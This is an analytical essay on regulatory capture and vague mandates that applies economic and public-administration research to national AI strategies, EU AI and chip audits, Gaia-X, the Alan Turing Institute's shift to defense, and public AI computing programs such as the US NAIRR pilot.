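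In *The Politics of Government Decision Making*, Laffont and Tirole (1991) center their model on an outside interest. Their 1988 working paper describes a legislature, an agency and a company whose costs are either low or high. The company knows its costs, the legislature does not, and the agency has some chance of finding out. The agency can prove what it has found or pretend to have found nothing, but it cannot invent evidence.

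A company with low costs wants the agency to keep them secret, so that it can pass for a high-cost company and keep the extra money. It can reward officials with cash, but more often it does so with future jobs or friendly relations, or by not criticizing the agency in public. A private employer in the career-concerns model wants the official with the best results, but here it may want the official who kept its low costs secret.

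These favors usually cost the company more than they are worth to the official. The legislature can outbid the company by rewarding the agency for evidence, and the reward it needs is:

value of silence to the company / (1 + λ)

Here λ is the company's extra cost of getting one dollar's worth of benefit to the agency. Suppose, for example, that silence is worth $10 million to the company and λ is 1. The legislature then has to offer the agency $5 million. It can also make silence less valuable by changing the contract for companies that appear to have high costs, so that the government reimburses more of their spending and lets them keep less of any savings. If silence is then worth only $4 million, the reward falls to $2 million. However, these companies then have less reason to cut their costs.

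Stigler had emphasized how much a group stands to gain and how easily it can organize. Laffont and Tirole added that influence also depends on what the group wants the agency to do. In their model, the agency's only power is to withhold information, so it is useful only to groups that benefit when the legislature is uninformed. An uninformed legislature orders less output. Neighbors of a polluting plant would welcome that, so their pressure adds to the company's. The plant's customers want more output, so they want the legislature to be informed. They have nothing to gain by bribing the agency and therefore have no influence, even if they are well organized.

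In the basic version of Laffont and Tirole's model, the legislature always prevents bribes. The threat of capture still leads to rigid rules and weak contracts, so a lack of scandals would not prove that the threat was small. Laffont and Tirole also assume that the legislature itself serves the public, which they admit is an oversimplification.

The legislature in this model knows exactly what it wants. A companion paper with the same main title, by Laffont and Tirole (1989), deals directly with vague mandates, which it defines as mandates that do not describe every situation that may arise. If lawmakers could foresee and describe every situation, they would need only a court to enforce their instructions. Since they cannot, someone has to decide the cases they left out, and that person may side with an interest group. A mandate can be vague in this sense even if it has only one goal.

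One model compares two ways to regulate a monopoly such as an electric utility. Under one, the agency can set prices and also pay the company from taxes. Under the other, it cannot pay the company and must set a price that covers the company's costs. An honest agency does better with both powers. But if the agency might help the company exaggerate its fixed costs, banning payments has an advantage, because the exaggeration then raises customers' bills and gives them a reason to investigate. When taxpayers cover the exaggerated cost, customers have no such reason, and no one else in the model investigates. The ban therefore looks better where customers can investigate easily.

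Taxpayers provide most of the money in a technology program, so it resembles an arrangement that nobody monitors. Laffont and Tirole thought that auditors and legislative committees could only imperfectly supply the missing oversight, because lawmakers would find it hard to set fair rewards for exposing problems of very different sizes, and the watchdogs might themselves be open to influence.

### Measuring goal ambiguity

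Public-administration researchers call vagueness "goal ambiguity", meaning the room an organization's goals leave for different interpretations. For decades they asserted that public agencies had more of it than companies and performed worse as a result, but the evidence was poor. In 2000, for example, Hal Rainey and Barry Bozeman reviewed surveys of managers and found no significant difference in goal ambiguity between government and business. Jung notes in a 2009 dissertation, *Goals, Ambiguity, and Performance in U.S. Federal Programs and Agencies*, that almost all the empirical studies before 2003 produced unexpected results or failed to support the theory.

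Young Han Chun and Rainey (2005) developed measures of four kinds of ambiguity for 115 US federal agencies, rather than asking managers whether their goals were clear. Three kinds were related to features such as an agency's age, its dependence on government funding and whether it was a regulator. The fourth, mission comprehension ambiguity, which concerns how easily people can understand the mission, was not related to these features.

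In a second article, Chun and Rainey compared these measures with four indicators of performance: managerial effectiveness, customer service, productivity and work quality. They took the indicators from a 2000 survey of federal employees and controlled for many other differences among agencies.

| Kind of ambiguity | What is unclear | Performance indicators with a reported negative relationship |
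|---|---|---|
| Mission comprehension | What the mission means | None |
| Directive | How to turn general goals into specific instructions | All four |
| Evaluative | How to judge progress | All four |
| Priority | Which goals matter most | Managerial effectiveness |

The evaluative measure corresponds closely to the measure of success, one of the five parts of a mandate, and the priority measure corresponds closely to another, the rule for conflicting goals. None of the four measures covers who should benefit. The result for mission comprehension suggests that a mission statement in plainer language would achieve little by itself.

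The indicators are employees' opinions, and staff who are frustrated by unclear goals may give their agency low marks for everything. Jung used scores from outside the agencies instead. Under President George W. Bush, the White House budget office rated federal programs with a questionnaire called the Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART), which produced separate scores for a program's design, planning, management and results, as well as an overall score. Jung analyzed 767 programs and measured three kinds of ambiguity:

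- Target ambiguity is the share of a program's goals that have no specific target.
- Timeline ambiguity reflects a lack of clear dates for meeting targets.
- Evaluation ambiguity is the share of performance measures that count outputs, such as reports published, instead of outcomes, such as lives saved.

All three were negatively related to PART scores after Jung accounted for differences such as a program's size, type and budget growth. They were also negatively related to the rate at which 97 agencies achieved their programs' goals. *Extending the theory of goal ambiguity to programs* (Jung, 2014) again reported negative relationships with PART scores and described its analysis as the first on a large sample of federal programs.

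These results are more consistent than the earlier ones, and they come from different samples and measures of performance. But a statistically significant relationship can be small, so a legislator cannot judge from significance alone how much a clearer mandate would improve a program.

### Problems with the causal claim

The clearest problem is that Jung's measures of ambiguity and performance overlap. *The Effects of Program Type and Goal Ambiguity On Performance* (Thomas and Jung, 2012) explains that the ambiguity measures come from the same PART data as the scores. PART's planning questions asked whether a program had specific measures, targets and timeframes, so a program without them would lose planning points almost by definition. The results score is a better test, but it depended partly on whether a program had met its targets, which a program without targets could hardly show. Goal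 achievement rates have a similar weakness, because an agency can raise its rate by choosing precise goals that are easy to reach.

The employee survey avoids this overlap because the ambiguity measures do not use its answers. It is therefore better evidence that ambiguity and poor performance go together, although opinions are a weaker measure of performance than results.

Nobody can say in advance which experiment will succeed or when its results will be useful, so a good research program may have few dated targets and may have to count outputs for years. Comparing research programs with, say, benefit payments could therefore make vagueness look harmful when the difference comes from the type of work. PART treated research and development as one of seven program types, and Thomas and Jung tested whether the effect of ambiguity varied by type. In their preliminary results, some kinds of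 ambiguity affected the scores of some types of program but not others. The average across all federal programs is therefore a poor guide to how ambiguity would affect a chip laboratory.

Politics could also cause both the vagueness and the poor performance. Legislators who disagree about a program may leave its priorities unspecified to get it passed, then keep fighting over it. Its managers would face an unclear mandate, unstable funding and hostile hearings, and clearer wording would fix only the mandate.

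Some evidence for this comes from *The Political Environment of Public Organizations*, Lee's 2006 dissertation on the same 115 agencies. Lee measured political salience, the attention an agency receives from Congress, the president and the media, and found that agencies receiving more attention had more evaluative and priority ambiguity. Politicians also pay attention to agencies they like, so attention doesn't necessarily indicate conflict, and an agency with unclear priorities may attract attention because people are fighting over them. Still, the finding makes it risky to attribute the whole difference in performance to ambiguity.

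Lee also examined four arrangements that might protect an agency from political pressure: its location within the government, control by a board, fixed terms for its leaders and required qualifications for them. All except location weakened the link between congressional attention and unclear priorities, but none weakened the same link for presidential attention. A board or fixed terms may therefore help a program keep its priorities under pressure from legislators, but these results give little reason to expect either to protect it from a president who wants to redirect it.

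A more convincing study would follow similar programs over several years while only some received clearer mandates, and would judge them all by results measured independently of their own targets.

None of this research measures capture, and even that study would measure only performance. A program that a few large companies control could have precise targets, meet all of them and earn a high PART score. Understaffing could also produce a low score in a program that no lobby cares about. To test whether vague mandates lead to capture, researchers would also need evidence of outside influence and its effects. The argument that vagueness makes capture more likely still rests on the reasoning of writers such as Lowi, on formal models and on individual cases.

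### Adding social goals to an agency

Tirole returned to these questions in 2023, when central banks were under pressure to fight climate change and competition authorities to consider inequality, jobs and the environment. He thought the goals were worthy but that most belonged to other parts of government. A carbon price would cut emissions more cheaply than having central banks buy green bonds, and central banks lack the staff to check borrowers' claims about emissions. If many agencies share responsibility for the climate, voters cannot tell which one to blame. Governments may also use the agencies' new duties as an excuse not to act themselves.

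Tirole's discussion of competition policy connects broad goals to capture more directly than the 1999 model does. Competition authorities normally block agreements among rivals that harm consumers. Once an authority may also weigh social benefits, companies can defend a merger or a cartel by exaggerating its environmental benefits. Critics of broader mandates had warned that green agreements could be a cover for fixing prices, and Tirole shared their concern. He thought some agreements could still be acceptable, such as a joint refusal to buy from a heavily polluting supplier when no company could afford to refuse alone. But he wanted the authority to have a clear rule for trading consumers' losses against environmental gains, and to check that companies kept their promises.

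Power companies in the Netherlands proposed a joint agreement to close coal plants, which would have removed 10% of the country's generating capacity and cost consumers about €75 million a year. The Dutch competition authority concluded that the closures would not reduce emissions, because the number of permits in the European carbon market would stay the same. It also calculated that even if emissions had fallen, the benefit would have been worth only €30 million, and it ruled against the agreement. That calculation depended on the price the authority put on carbon, and a higher price could have favored the companies. Tirole therefore wanted the government to give agencies the price instead of leaving each to choose its own.

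Tirole also warned that an agency given broader goals could lose its independence. Politicians let central banks set interest rates on their own because the banks have a limited task and the public can judge how well they do it. A central bank that decides which industries deserve cheaper credit makes a choice that voters expect elected politicians to make. When goals conflict, he suggested, it may be better to give them to separate agencies that argue for them openly and let someone such as a prime minister settle the dispute.

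## Public-interest language in national AI strategies and institutes, 2017 to 2026

Canada published the first national AI strategy in 2017, and dozens of governments followed. A strategy usually comes before the laws, budgets and agencies that carry it out, so it gives a government an early chance to decide how much weight each goal deserves, as Tirole recommended.

### Five strategies compared

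In 2020 Samar Fatima, Kevin Desouza and Gregory Dawson published a content analysis of 34 national AI plans, comparing what governments had written about public services, industry, data, governance and skills. Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach later read a smaller set of documents from China, the United States, France and Germany more closely. They found that all four governments described AI in similar terms, as inevitable, disruptive and the object of international competition, and argued that national leaders had to act. The governments differed much more in the kind of society they hoped AI would produce. The sample is small, and another reader might interpret the documents differently.

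The table below shows which parts of a mandate appear in five more recent strategies. The American entry draws on an executive order of January 2025 and the action plan that followed in July. The British wording comes from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), and the target from the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) announced the taskforce that now operates alongside the science department. The European entry combines the joint plans of 2018 and 2021 with the AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025. India's entry comes from the IndiaAI Mission of 2024, and China's from the State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025.

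| | Stated purpose | Beneficiaries | Targets and dates | Rule for conflicting goals | Responsible body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security" | American workers, in general terms | More than 90 actions, no overall numerical target | None | White House advisers |
| United Kingdom | "unlock the opportunities of AI in every postcode" | Everyone, and "home grown AI firms" | 20 times more public computing power for AI by 2030 | None in the 2025 plan | Science department and Prime Minister's AI Taskforce |
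| European Union | "AI ecosystem of excellence and trust" | Start-ups and small companies, among others | 75% of firms using AI by 2030; triple data center capacity in five to seven years | None | European Commission, including its AI Office |
| India | "Making AI in India and Making AI Work for India" | Start-ups, researchers and the public | At least 10,000 AI chips, within a five-year budget | None | IndiaAI, a division of a state-owned company |
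| China | An "intelligent economy" and "intelligent society" | Industry, consumers and public services | 70% take-up of AI devices and agents by 2027, 90% by 2030 | None | National Development and Reform Commission |

All five governments put somebody in charge, and four set numerical targets for chips, data centers or how widely people use AI. In Jung's terms, these targets measure outputs instead of outcomes. For example, a company that bought a useless AI tool would still count toward Europe's 75% target.

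None of the governments ranked its goals, though the goals could conflict. For example, the quickest way to bring good AI to a clinic in a remote part of Britain may be to buy it from an American company, which would do nothing for British firms. An official could cite the same sentence in the strategy to defend buying from either an American or a British company.

### AI Now's criticism and the case for leaving detail until later

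The AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of large technology companies, examined American industrial policy on AI from 2019 to 2023. It found "a glaring lack of any coherent substantive vision for the public good".

The essay starts from an April 2023 speech in which Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, promised public investment that would not pick winners. AI Now credited him with separating the national interest from the interests of the largest American companies, but argued that the administration's AI programs did not follow through. AI Now asked "progress toward what?" in response to the assumption behind them that advances in AI were progress.

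AI Now's main examples were the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidizes American chip factories, and a plan to give researchers access to shared computing. AI Now thought both assumed without proof that more computing power would produce innovation, resilience or competition, and that these would benefit the public enough to justify the cost. A few companies already dominated chips and cloud computing, so public money might strengthen them. Officials said the research plan would "democratize" AI, but AI Now thought it did nothing to reduce that concentration and feared it could increase it. Chip factories and data centers also use a lot of energy, which could set back the administration's climate policy.

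The complaint is about purpose more than numbers. AI Now itself reports that supporters of the CHIPS Act wanted to raise research funding from 0.7% to 1% of the economy. That goal is exact, but it measures government spending rather than public benefit. The same objection applies to the 2025 executive order, which seeks "global AI dominance", because a country can stay ahead of its rivals without most of its people gaining anything.

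AI Now's comparison with green technology is less convincing. AI Now argued that the climate crisis had united a broad coalition around clear objectives, which AI lacked. But progress on climate can be measured in tons of carbon, while AI has so many uses that any single objective would leave most of them out. Supporters of green subsidies also disagree about whether cheap imported solar panels are a success.

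Defenders of broad strategies can reply that governments use them to signal their priorities to investors, universities and agencies, and that the detail belongs in later laws, budgets and contracts, whose drafters will know more about the technology. This division of labor is reasonable as long as somebody eventually supplies the detail. Independent auditors in the EU have checked whether anyone did.

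### The EU's targets for AI investment

The European Court of Auditors, which examines EU spending, published its audit of EU action on AI in May 2024. The European Commission and the member states had agreed AI plans in 2018 and 2021, which the auditors considered comprehensive and broadly in line with good international practice. But they also found that the framework for coordinating investment was still unfinished more than five years after the first plan.

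The EU's 2018 target was €20 billion of public and private investment in AI over three years, then €20 billion every year for the following decade. EU auditors called the targets "too vague and outdated". The targets had not changed since 2018, and it was unclear how much each member state would contribute. The Commission planned to provide €1 billion a year, or 5% of the annual total. The rest depended on national governments and companies, and four member states still had no AI strategy.

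The auditors found that coordination had only "limited effects" because the Commission lacked the necessary powers and information. The Commission had increased spending on research projects but had not attracted much more private money to them. It had also failed to set up a proper system for monitoring how the investments performed, and shared facilities for testing AI were slow to open.

The auditors and the Commission disagreed even about the Commission's own spending. Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024) reported a €600 million shortfall caused by the late start of the EU's main research program in 2021. In its formal reply, the European Commission (2024) wrote that more than €3 billion had gone into calls for proposals in 2021 and 2022, well above its plan. Both could be right if they were counting different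 things, such as money offered and money committed.

The auditors recommended a common system for labeling AI spending, which would help settle such disputes, but the Commission refused. EU institutions had agreed to track spending on climate, biodiversity and gender equality across the whole budget, and the Commission argued that adding AI would require new legal provisions and more paperwork for all funding recipients.

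Altogether the auditors made eight separate requests, and the Commission accepted four.

| Request | Commission's answer |
|---|---|
| Reassess the investment targets | Accepted; generative AI had made the 2018 figure useless as a benchmark |
| Agree on a target for each country | Refused; it could fragment investment and duplicate work in popular fields |
| Monitor the plan's progress regularly | Accepted |
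| Consider a dedicated fund for small AI companies | Refused; existing programs were enough |
| Give small companies a single access point to EU facilities | Accepted |
| Label AI spending across the EU budget | Refused; too much paperwork and no legal basis |
| Set measurable performance targets specific to AI | Refused; the technology was changing too fast |
| Do more to get research results used | Accepted |

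The Commission had a fair argument against national targets. Training a powerful AI model takes so much computing that a few shared projects would achieve more than 27 countries each spending a little on the same fashionable ones. But a joint target with no national shares lets every government wait for the others. The Commission could have asked each country to contribute to shared projects, which would have made countries responsible without splitting up the money.

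The Commission's objection to performance indicators is weaker. It wrote that AI-specific indicators "might not be relevant" because the technology was evolving so quickly. In the same reply, it noted that one of its programs already had three indicators related to AI, including how much companies used its testing facilities, so it could evidently measure some things despite the pace of change. The Commission was also refusing to put the missing detail into later instruments, where defenders of broad strategies say such detail belongs.

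National ministers took a position between the two. In November 2024 the Council of the European Union agreed that measurable targets and indicators were necessary, but warned against adding to the burden on recipients and governments. Agence Europe reported that the member states also wanted to revise the 2018 investment targets and the whole plan.

In February 2025 the European Commission announced InvestAI, an effort to mobilize €200 billion, most of it from private investors and therefore outside the Commission's control. The Commission's April action plan added the goal of tripling data center capacity. These figures are much larger than the one from 2018, but they still measure investment and infrastructure.

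### A precise target for chips

The EU's chip strategy set a much more exact goal of making 20% of the world's cutting-edge and sustainable chips, by value, in Europe by 2030. The Commission made this the main objective of the Chips Act, a package it presented in February 2022 after a shortage had forced German carmakers to cut production sharply.

The European Court of Auditors' *The EU's strategy for microchips* (2025) concluded that Europe was very unlikely to reach its target of 20% of the global microchip market by 2030. The Commission's own forecast was 11.7%. Reaching 20% would require the EU to roughly quadruple its production capacity by 2030. A 2013 strategy had also aimed to raise Europe's market share. European capacity grew by 63% between 2012 and 2022, but Europe's share fell because capacity in the rest of the world grew faster.

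The Commission replaced the 2013 strategy without fully evaluating why it had failed or carrying out a full impact assessment of the new one. It cited the urgency of the shortage, though the auditors noted that many of the old strategy's actions ran only to 2020, so work on a successor was already overdue.

The target also had a basic measurement problem. The Commission defined cutting-edge chips as those below 5 nanometers, where the nanometer figure is a label for how advanced the manufacturing process is. In 2020 only two companies, one in Taiwan and one in South Korea, made chips even at 5 nanometers. Factories in the EU could make nothing below 22 nanometers, so Europe was starting from about zero by the target's own definition.

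The Commission nevertheless used a baseline of 10% and presented the goal as doubling Europe's share. It based that figure on the revenues of companies headquartered in the EU, at every stage of the chip business. The auditors describe the 11.7% forecast similarly, as a share of the whole industry's revenue, so it may overstate Europe's position in the advanced chips that the target was supposed to be about.

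Apart from its headline figure of 20%, the strategy was again vague. The law listed nine indicators for its research work, such as the number of active competence centers, but set no target for any of them. It also set no target for how many new factories should apply for state aid. The national plans that the auditors examined did not mention any contribution to the 20% figure, and officials and chipmakers told the auditors they saw it as an aspiration.

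The Commission was directly responsible for about €4.5 billion of the €86 billion or more that it expected governments and companies to invest. That is roughly 5%, the same share as in the AI plan. The Commission approved state aid for chip factories but had no mandate to coordinate national investments, and it tracked some of them through press releases.

The number may also have favored the wrong chips. The pandemic shortage had mostly affected older, mainstream chips, and a survey of European companies found that most of their demand was for chips of 65 to 90 nanometers. More than 30% of the EU's imports of mainstream chips came from China. The Chips Act did allow state aid for factories that made them, as long as some part of the process was innovative. But the auditors could not tell whether the strategy covered these chips adequately, because nobody had done the analysis.

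Chip factories are so expensive that a few large companies receive most of the aid, and the auditors warned that losing one project could disrupt the whole plan. In July 2025, three months after the audit, Intel canceled a roughly €30 billion factory in Magdeburg, Germany.

Large manufacturers stood to gain from the program, but the audit contains no evidence that they chose the 20% target or steered the program to their own benefit. The auditors found that the projects they examined generally matched the strategy's aims. This looks like an ordinary failure, in which the Commission promised a result it had neither the money nor the authority to produce.

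Because the target was exact, the auditors could warn in 2025, five years before the deadline, that the plan would miss it. In their work on AI, by contrast, they had to spend much of their effort establishing that nobody had a complete picture. But the target's precision did not correct the wrong baseline or give anyone the power to meet it. The auditors asked the Commission to check urgently whether its ambitions were realistic, and to give the next strategy "clear, timebound and realistic objectives".

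### Gaia-X and the meaning of sovereignty

Germany presented Gaia-X in 2019 as a way to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud companies. France joined, and in 2020 a group of 22 German and French companies and organizations set up an association to run it. The association writes common rules for cloud services and data sharing, so that customers can see where their data is and move it between providers. It has not built the European rival to Amazon that many people expected.

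The founders promised "sovereignty", which could mean either that Europeans buy from European companies or that customers keep control of their data no matter who stores it. American providers threaten the first kind of sovereignty, but rules meant to secure the second are more useful if the biggest providers accept them.

In 2021, the Gaia-X association admitted Amazon, Microsoft and Google, along with the Chinese companies Alibaba and Huawei. Only companies with headquarters in Europe could sit on its board, but the others could join the groups that worked on the technical rules. That November, the French cloud company Scaleway announced that it was leaving, complaining that the project had strayed from its purpose and was reinforcing the existing market. Gaia-X also developed labels for cloud services and reserved the highest level for providers under European control.

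The case for capture is that the American companies gained a role in writing rules meant to reduce dependence on them, and could advertise their membership to European customers. They had an obvious motive to keep the rules weak. But admitting foreign companies was consistent with the founders' plan for an open association, and nobody has shown that foreign members changed a particular rule in their favor. Scaleway also competed with the American companies and would have gained from their exclusion.

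Synergy Research Group, which tracks cloud spending, estimates that European providers' share of the European cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and then stayed about level. Much of the decline came before Gaia-X had finished any rules. Excluding American providers from Gaia-X would probably not have reversed the decline, because the association could not buy or build anything and so could not make customers switch.

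Gaia-X is therefore better described as drift than as capture. An association that sets standards needs members, and the largest providers were the most valuable ones to have. If the founders had always meant customer control by "sovereignty", even "drift" is too strong, and the disappointed companies had understood the term differently.

### The Alan Turing Institute and the turn to defense

The British government set up the Alan Turing Institute in 2015 as a national center for data science and added AI to its remit in 2017. It is an independent charity backed by more than a dozen universities, and the government is its main funder. Its 2023 strategy focused on health, the environment, and defense and security.

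A panel reviewed the institute for its public funder, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. In the resulting report, the EPSRC (2024) recognized the value of a national institute, and Jean Innes, the institute's chief executive at the time, looked forward to advancing AI "for the public good". The panel was less satisfied with how the universities and the funder governed the institute. Times Higher Education quoted the panel's finding that governance was "one of the barriers to fulfilling the national institute role".

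In July 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote to the Alan Turing Institute demanding that it "prioritise defence, national security and sovereign capabilities" (Villegas, 2025, *Technology secretary demands national AI institute focus on defence*). He acknowledged that the institute was independent, but the BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence* reported that he also suggested replacing its leadership team and linked further government investment to the changes he wanted.

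The institute agreed within weeks. In a reply published in part by The Stack, Innes and the chair, Douglas Gurr, promised to "step up" work on Kyle's three priorities and described protecting the country as a duty. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* later reported that 78 projects had left the institute's portfolio. Innes stepped down that September.

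The upheaval had causes besides Kyle's letter. An opinion piece in UnHerd (2025) blamed the institute's weak record and described earlier criticism that it had little impact on British AI and had failed to prepare the government for major advances. Some staff complained to the Charity Commission about what they called a toxic culture. The piece dismissed them as people whose projects had been cut for lack of money, but staff with a personal grievance can still be right. The money troubles do suggest that some of the 78 projects would have ended even without the letter.

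UKRI, the government's research funding agency, then made the new direction official. Its *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* reported "clear evidence of scientific excellence" but found that strategic alignment and value for money were "not yet satisfactory". It recommended a single mission centered on national resilience, security and defense, and the return of outside scientific advice. Ministers had been urging this focus for some time (UKTN, 2026), and the independent reviewers reached the conclusion that the government had already announced.

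The evidence that the institute was redirected is unusually direct, because a minister put the new purpose in writing and attached funding to it, and the institute's leaders accepted. Defense and security agencies should benefit most, while researchers in other fields lose support. The main evidence for capture would be lobbying by defense companies, and there is no sign that they lobbied for the change. Capture by the universities before 2025 is more plausible, since they had a large part in a structure that reviewers considered an obstacle, but the published findings do not show that the universities used that structure to steer money toward themselves.

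An elected government is entitled to change what it pays for, but Kyle did so without a new law. The institute's broad purpose gave its trustees little basis for refusing, because defending the country is also a public good. A charter that guaranteed health research a share of the budget might have forced a more open argument, though ministers could still have stopped paying.

George Williamson, who used to run the unit that builds gadgets for Britain's spy agencies, took over the institute in 2026. *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off* (Stan, 2026) reported that he had made "national resilience" the institute's main focus. He argued that Britain needed some AI that no foreign government or company could withdraw. The risk was real, because the United States had temporarily blocked foreign access to the most capable models of the American company Anthropic that June.

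His version of resilience covers protecting critical systems and detecting disinformation from foreign states, and he also suggested building smaller, nationally owned models for start-ups. This is a wide range of work for a single-purpose institute. In late October, an advertisement in The Alan Turing Institute's *Vacancy Search Results* for a scientist to work on "sovereign" language models still listed the environment and sustainability among the institute's mission areas, though the text may just have been out of date.

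UKRI had also asked for a plan with "critical success factors" by September 2026, to be followed by an independent assessment. These would give the institute a measure of success as well as a clearer priority. At the end of November, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported that reviewers saw "positive progress" on value for taxpayers' money.

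## Public computing programs for AI, 2020 to 2026

Several of the AI strategies came with a promise to buy what researchers call "public compute", or computing power provided with public money to chosen groups of users. Chip-hours are scarce, so somebody has to decide who gets them, even if the strategy names no beneficiaries.

### Why governments buy computing power

Governments have owned supercomputers for decades and used them mainly for weather forecasting, weapons research and science. Large AI models need different chips in far greater numbers, and companies own most of these chips. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four AI chips at a time. Of the respondents, 85% had no budget for cloud computing (renting a company's machines over the internet). *US should help hospitals and universities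 build AI* (Klosowski, 2026) cites Stanford University's finding that companies made more than 90% of the notable models it tracked for 2025.

Some governments fund public computing for AI because they fear falling behind other countries or depending on foreign suppliers. Others want to support research that companies have little commercial reason to do, or to help start-ups that cannot afford market prices. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, points out that pursuing national competitiveness can conflict with supporting a wider range of public-interest uses. A government that wants a world-class national model might reserve thousands of chips for one developer for months. But people interviewed for the study said that most researchers and start-ups need only a small cluster, and often need help running it.

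### Four forms and several meanings of "public"

Davies and Vipra reviewed documents, interviewed more than 20 policymakers and experts on programs in places including Canada, the EU, India, the UK and the US, and held two roundtables with academics and civil society groups. They sorted the programs into four types.

| Form | What public money pays for | Examples | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| General supercomputers | Large machines for many kinds of science | US Energy Department machines, the EU's shared supercomputers | Spreading money too thinly across different kinds of computing |
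| AI-specific machines | Clusters of AI chips, with support for users | AI research resources in the UK and US | Strengthening monopolies, unless the government also acts on competition |
| Decentralized networks | Links among smaller regional data centers | City-owned data centers in China | No proof yet that it works at national scale |
| Vouchers and subsidies | Time on commercial clouds | India's AI mission | Subsidizing established companies and losing control |

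The categories overlap. The American program, for example, combines government-funded machines with credits for commercial clouds.

Choosing between general-purpose and AI-specific machines is difficult. Britain built its ARCHER2 supercomputer entirely from general-purpose processors, which some experts now consider a poor choice because such processors are poorly suited to AI. But interviewees warned that a government buying AI-specific hardware has fewer suppliers to choose from and therefore less bargaining power.

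Davies and Vipra call a program "public" if the government funds it, but they also list stricter definitions. The Mozilla Foundation, which supported their study, expects public AI to create shared resources, put people's needs first and favor uses that the market neglects. The Public AI Network asks for affordable access for everyone, public control over development and permanent protection for what the public has paid for. Common Wealth, a British think tank, wants the public to own the AI itself.

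A program can meet one definition of public computing and fail another. A voucher that lets a university rent chips from a private cloud is publicly funded and perhaps open to public use, but the public owns nothing when the voucher runs out. A state-owned supercomputer that only a defense ministry could use would meet a definition based on ownership but not one based on access.

The study provides good evidence of what the programs' designers intended, but weaker evidence of who benefited, because several interviewees worked on the programs and the study did not measure how much computing each group of users received.

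### The 2021 objection to an American research cloud

The US government set up a task force under a 2020 law to design the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which was meant to "democratize" AI research by giving researchers shared computing and data. When the task force asked for comments in 2021, AI Now and another research group, Data & Society, told it to reconsider the whole idea. AI Now later attacked the plan again in its essay on industrial policy.

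AI Now Institute and Data & Society's *Request for Information (RFI) on an Implementation Plan* (2021) argued that in the short to medium term the government would have to license the infrastructure from the large technology companies. A program meant to reduce those companies' control over AI research would then pay them to expand. It would also make researchers more dependent on the companies' tools and make the companies harder to regulate.

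The two groups supported this prediction with statements from the plan's own advocates. John Etchemendy, a director of Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, had told *Science* that building a supercomputer center would be "a huge mistake" because it would be out of date within a few years. He preferred commercial clouds, whose owners kept investing in them. The National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, also favored a partnership with industry. Its members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

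The companies therefore had a motive to influence the proposal and were represented on a body that advised the government. But universities, which had an obvious need for the resource, were also lobbying for it. The commission's membership shows that the companies helped shape the proposal, but not that it would have been different without them.

AI Now and Data & Society also objected to the plan's idea of AI research, which they thought favored work that needed huge datasets and powerful machines, while lawyers, historians and community groups studying AI's effects needed other kinds of support. The two organizations suggested spending the money on scholarships, fellowships and neglected disciplines instead, and pausing the project until the government had worked out how to protect the privacy of people in its data. These objections would apply even if the government built all the machines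 itself.

### The pilot and its suppliers

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic research, to start a pilot of a public computing program for AI within 90 days. NSF launched it in January 2024 with ten other federal agencies and 25 companies, nonprofits and foundations. In *Democratizing the future of AI R&D*, NSF said the pilot would "democratize access" to the resources needed for responsible AI. NSF also expected cooperation with industry to lead to commercial products and "new markets and revenue streams".

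The companies contributed their services to the National AI Research Resource pilot. Nvidia's *US National Science Foundation Launches National AI Research Resource Pilot* put the company's contribution at $30 million over two years. Of that, $24 million was computing on Nvidia's platform, according to IAPP's *US NSF launches AI research compendium project with industry backers*. Microsoft offered $20 million in cloud credits, and OpenAI offered $1 million in credits for AI safety research. Davies and Vipra give totals of $80 million from private partners and $30 million from the federal government.

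By those figures, private partners provided 73% of a program that the government called a public resource. But this share probably understates the government's role, because the government had already paid for many of the machines. A company can also value its credits at list price, even though providing spare capacity may cost it much less.

FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects* reported that 27 projects would use computers funded by NSF and eight would use the Energy Department's. The 2021 prediction that the resource would have to rely on licensed infrastructure was therefore wrong about who would operate the machines, although it was more accurate about who would make the chips.

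*Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025), a September 2025 guide for applicants, listed the available systems. Five university-run systems had 1,360 H100-generation Nvidia chips in total, and most of the older AI chips on the list were also Nvidia's. The list also included smaller systems with chips from Cerebras, Intel and others.

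The guide listed the commercial clouds of Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "On Pause." Those of Microsoft, IBM and a smaller company, Voltage Park, were still available. Brooks (2025) had reported in July that Voltage Park would donate a million hours on H100 chips, about the same as running 114 chips nonstop for a year. Researchers planning projects around donated computing had to allow for the possibility that the offer might change.

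### How the pilot divides its computing

An applicant for a full-sized allocation writes up to three pages on the project, the computing it needs and the team. At least two reviewers assess each proposal, and a committee matches the successful ones to particular machines or services. The committee includes a representative from every organization that supplies resources, and it can reduce a request or move it to another system.

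A seat on that committee gives suppliers a chance to influence who gets which resources. They could favor projects that show off their products, for example, or pass over research that might embarrass them. Michael and Middelkoop describe one safeguard, which lets applicants who want only government-funded resources ask to keep their proposals hidden from private partners. Suppliers also have a practical reason to take part, because they know whether a job will run on their machines. There is no evidence that they have used their seats to steer awards toward their own interests.

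Some companies work directly with selected research teams through "Deep Partnerships". *Two Years In*, an account by OpenMined, a nonprofit partner, dates this track to August 2025 and mentions that an allocations working group approved one of its projects, on removing identifying details from medical text.

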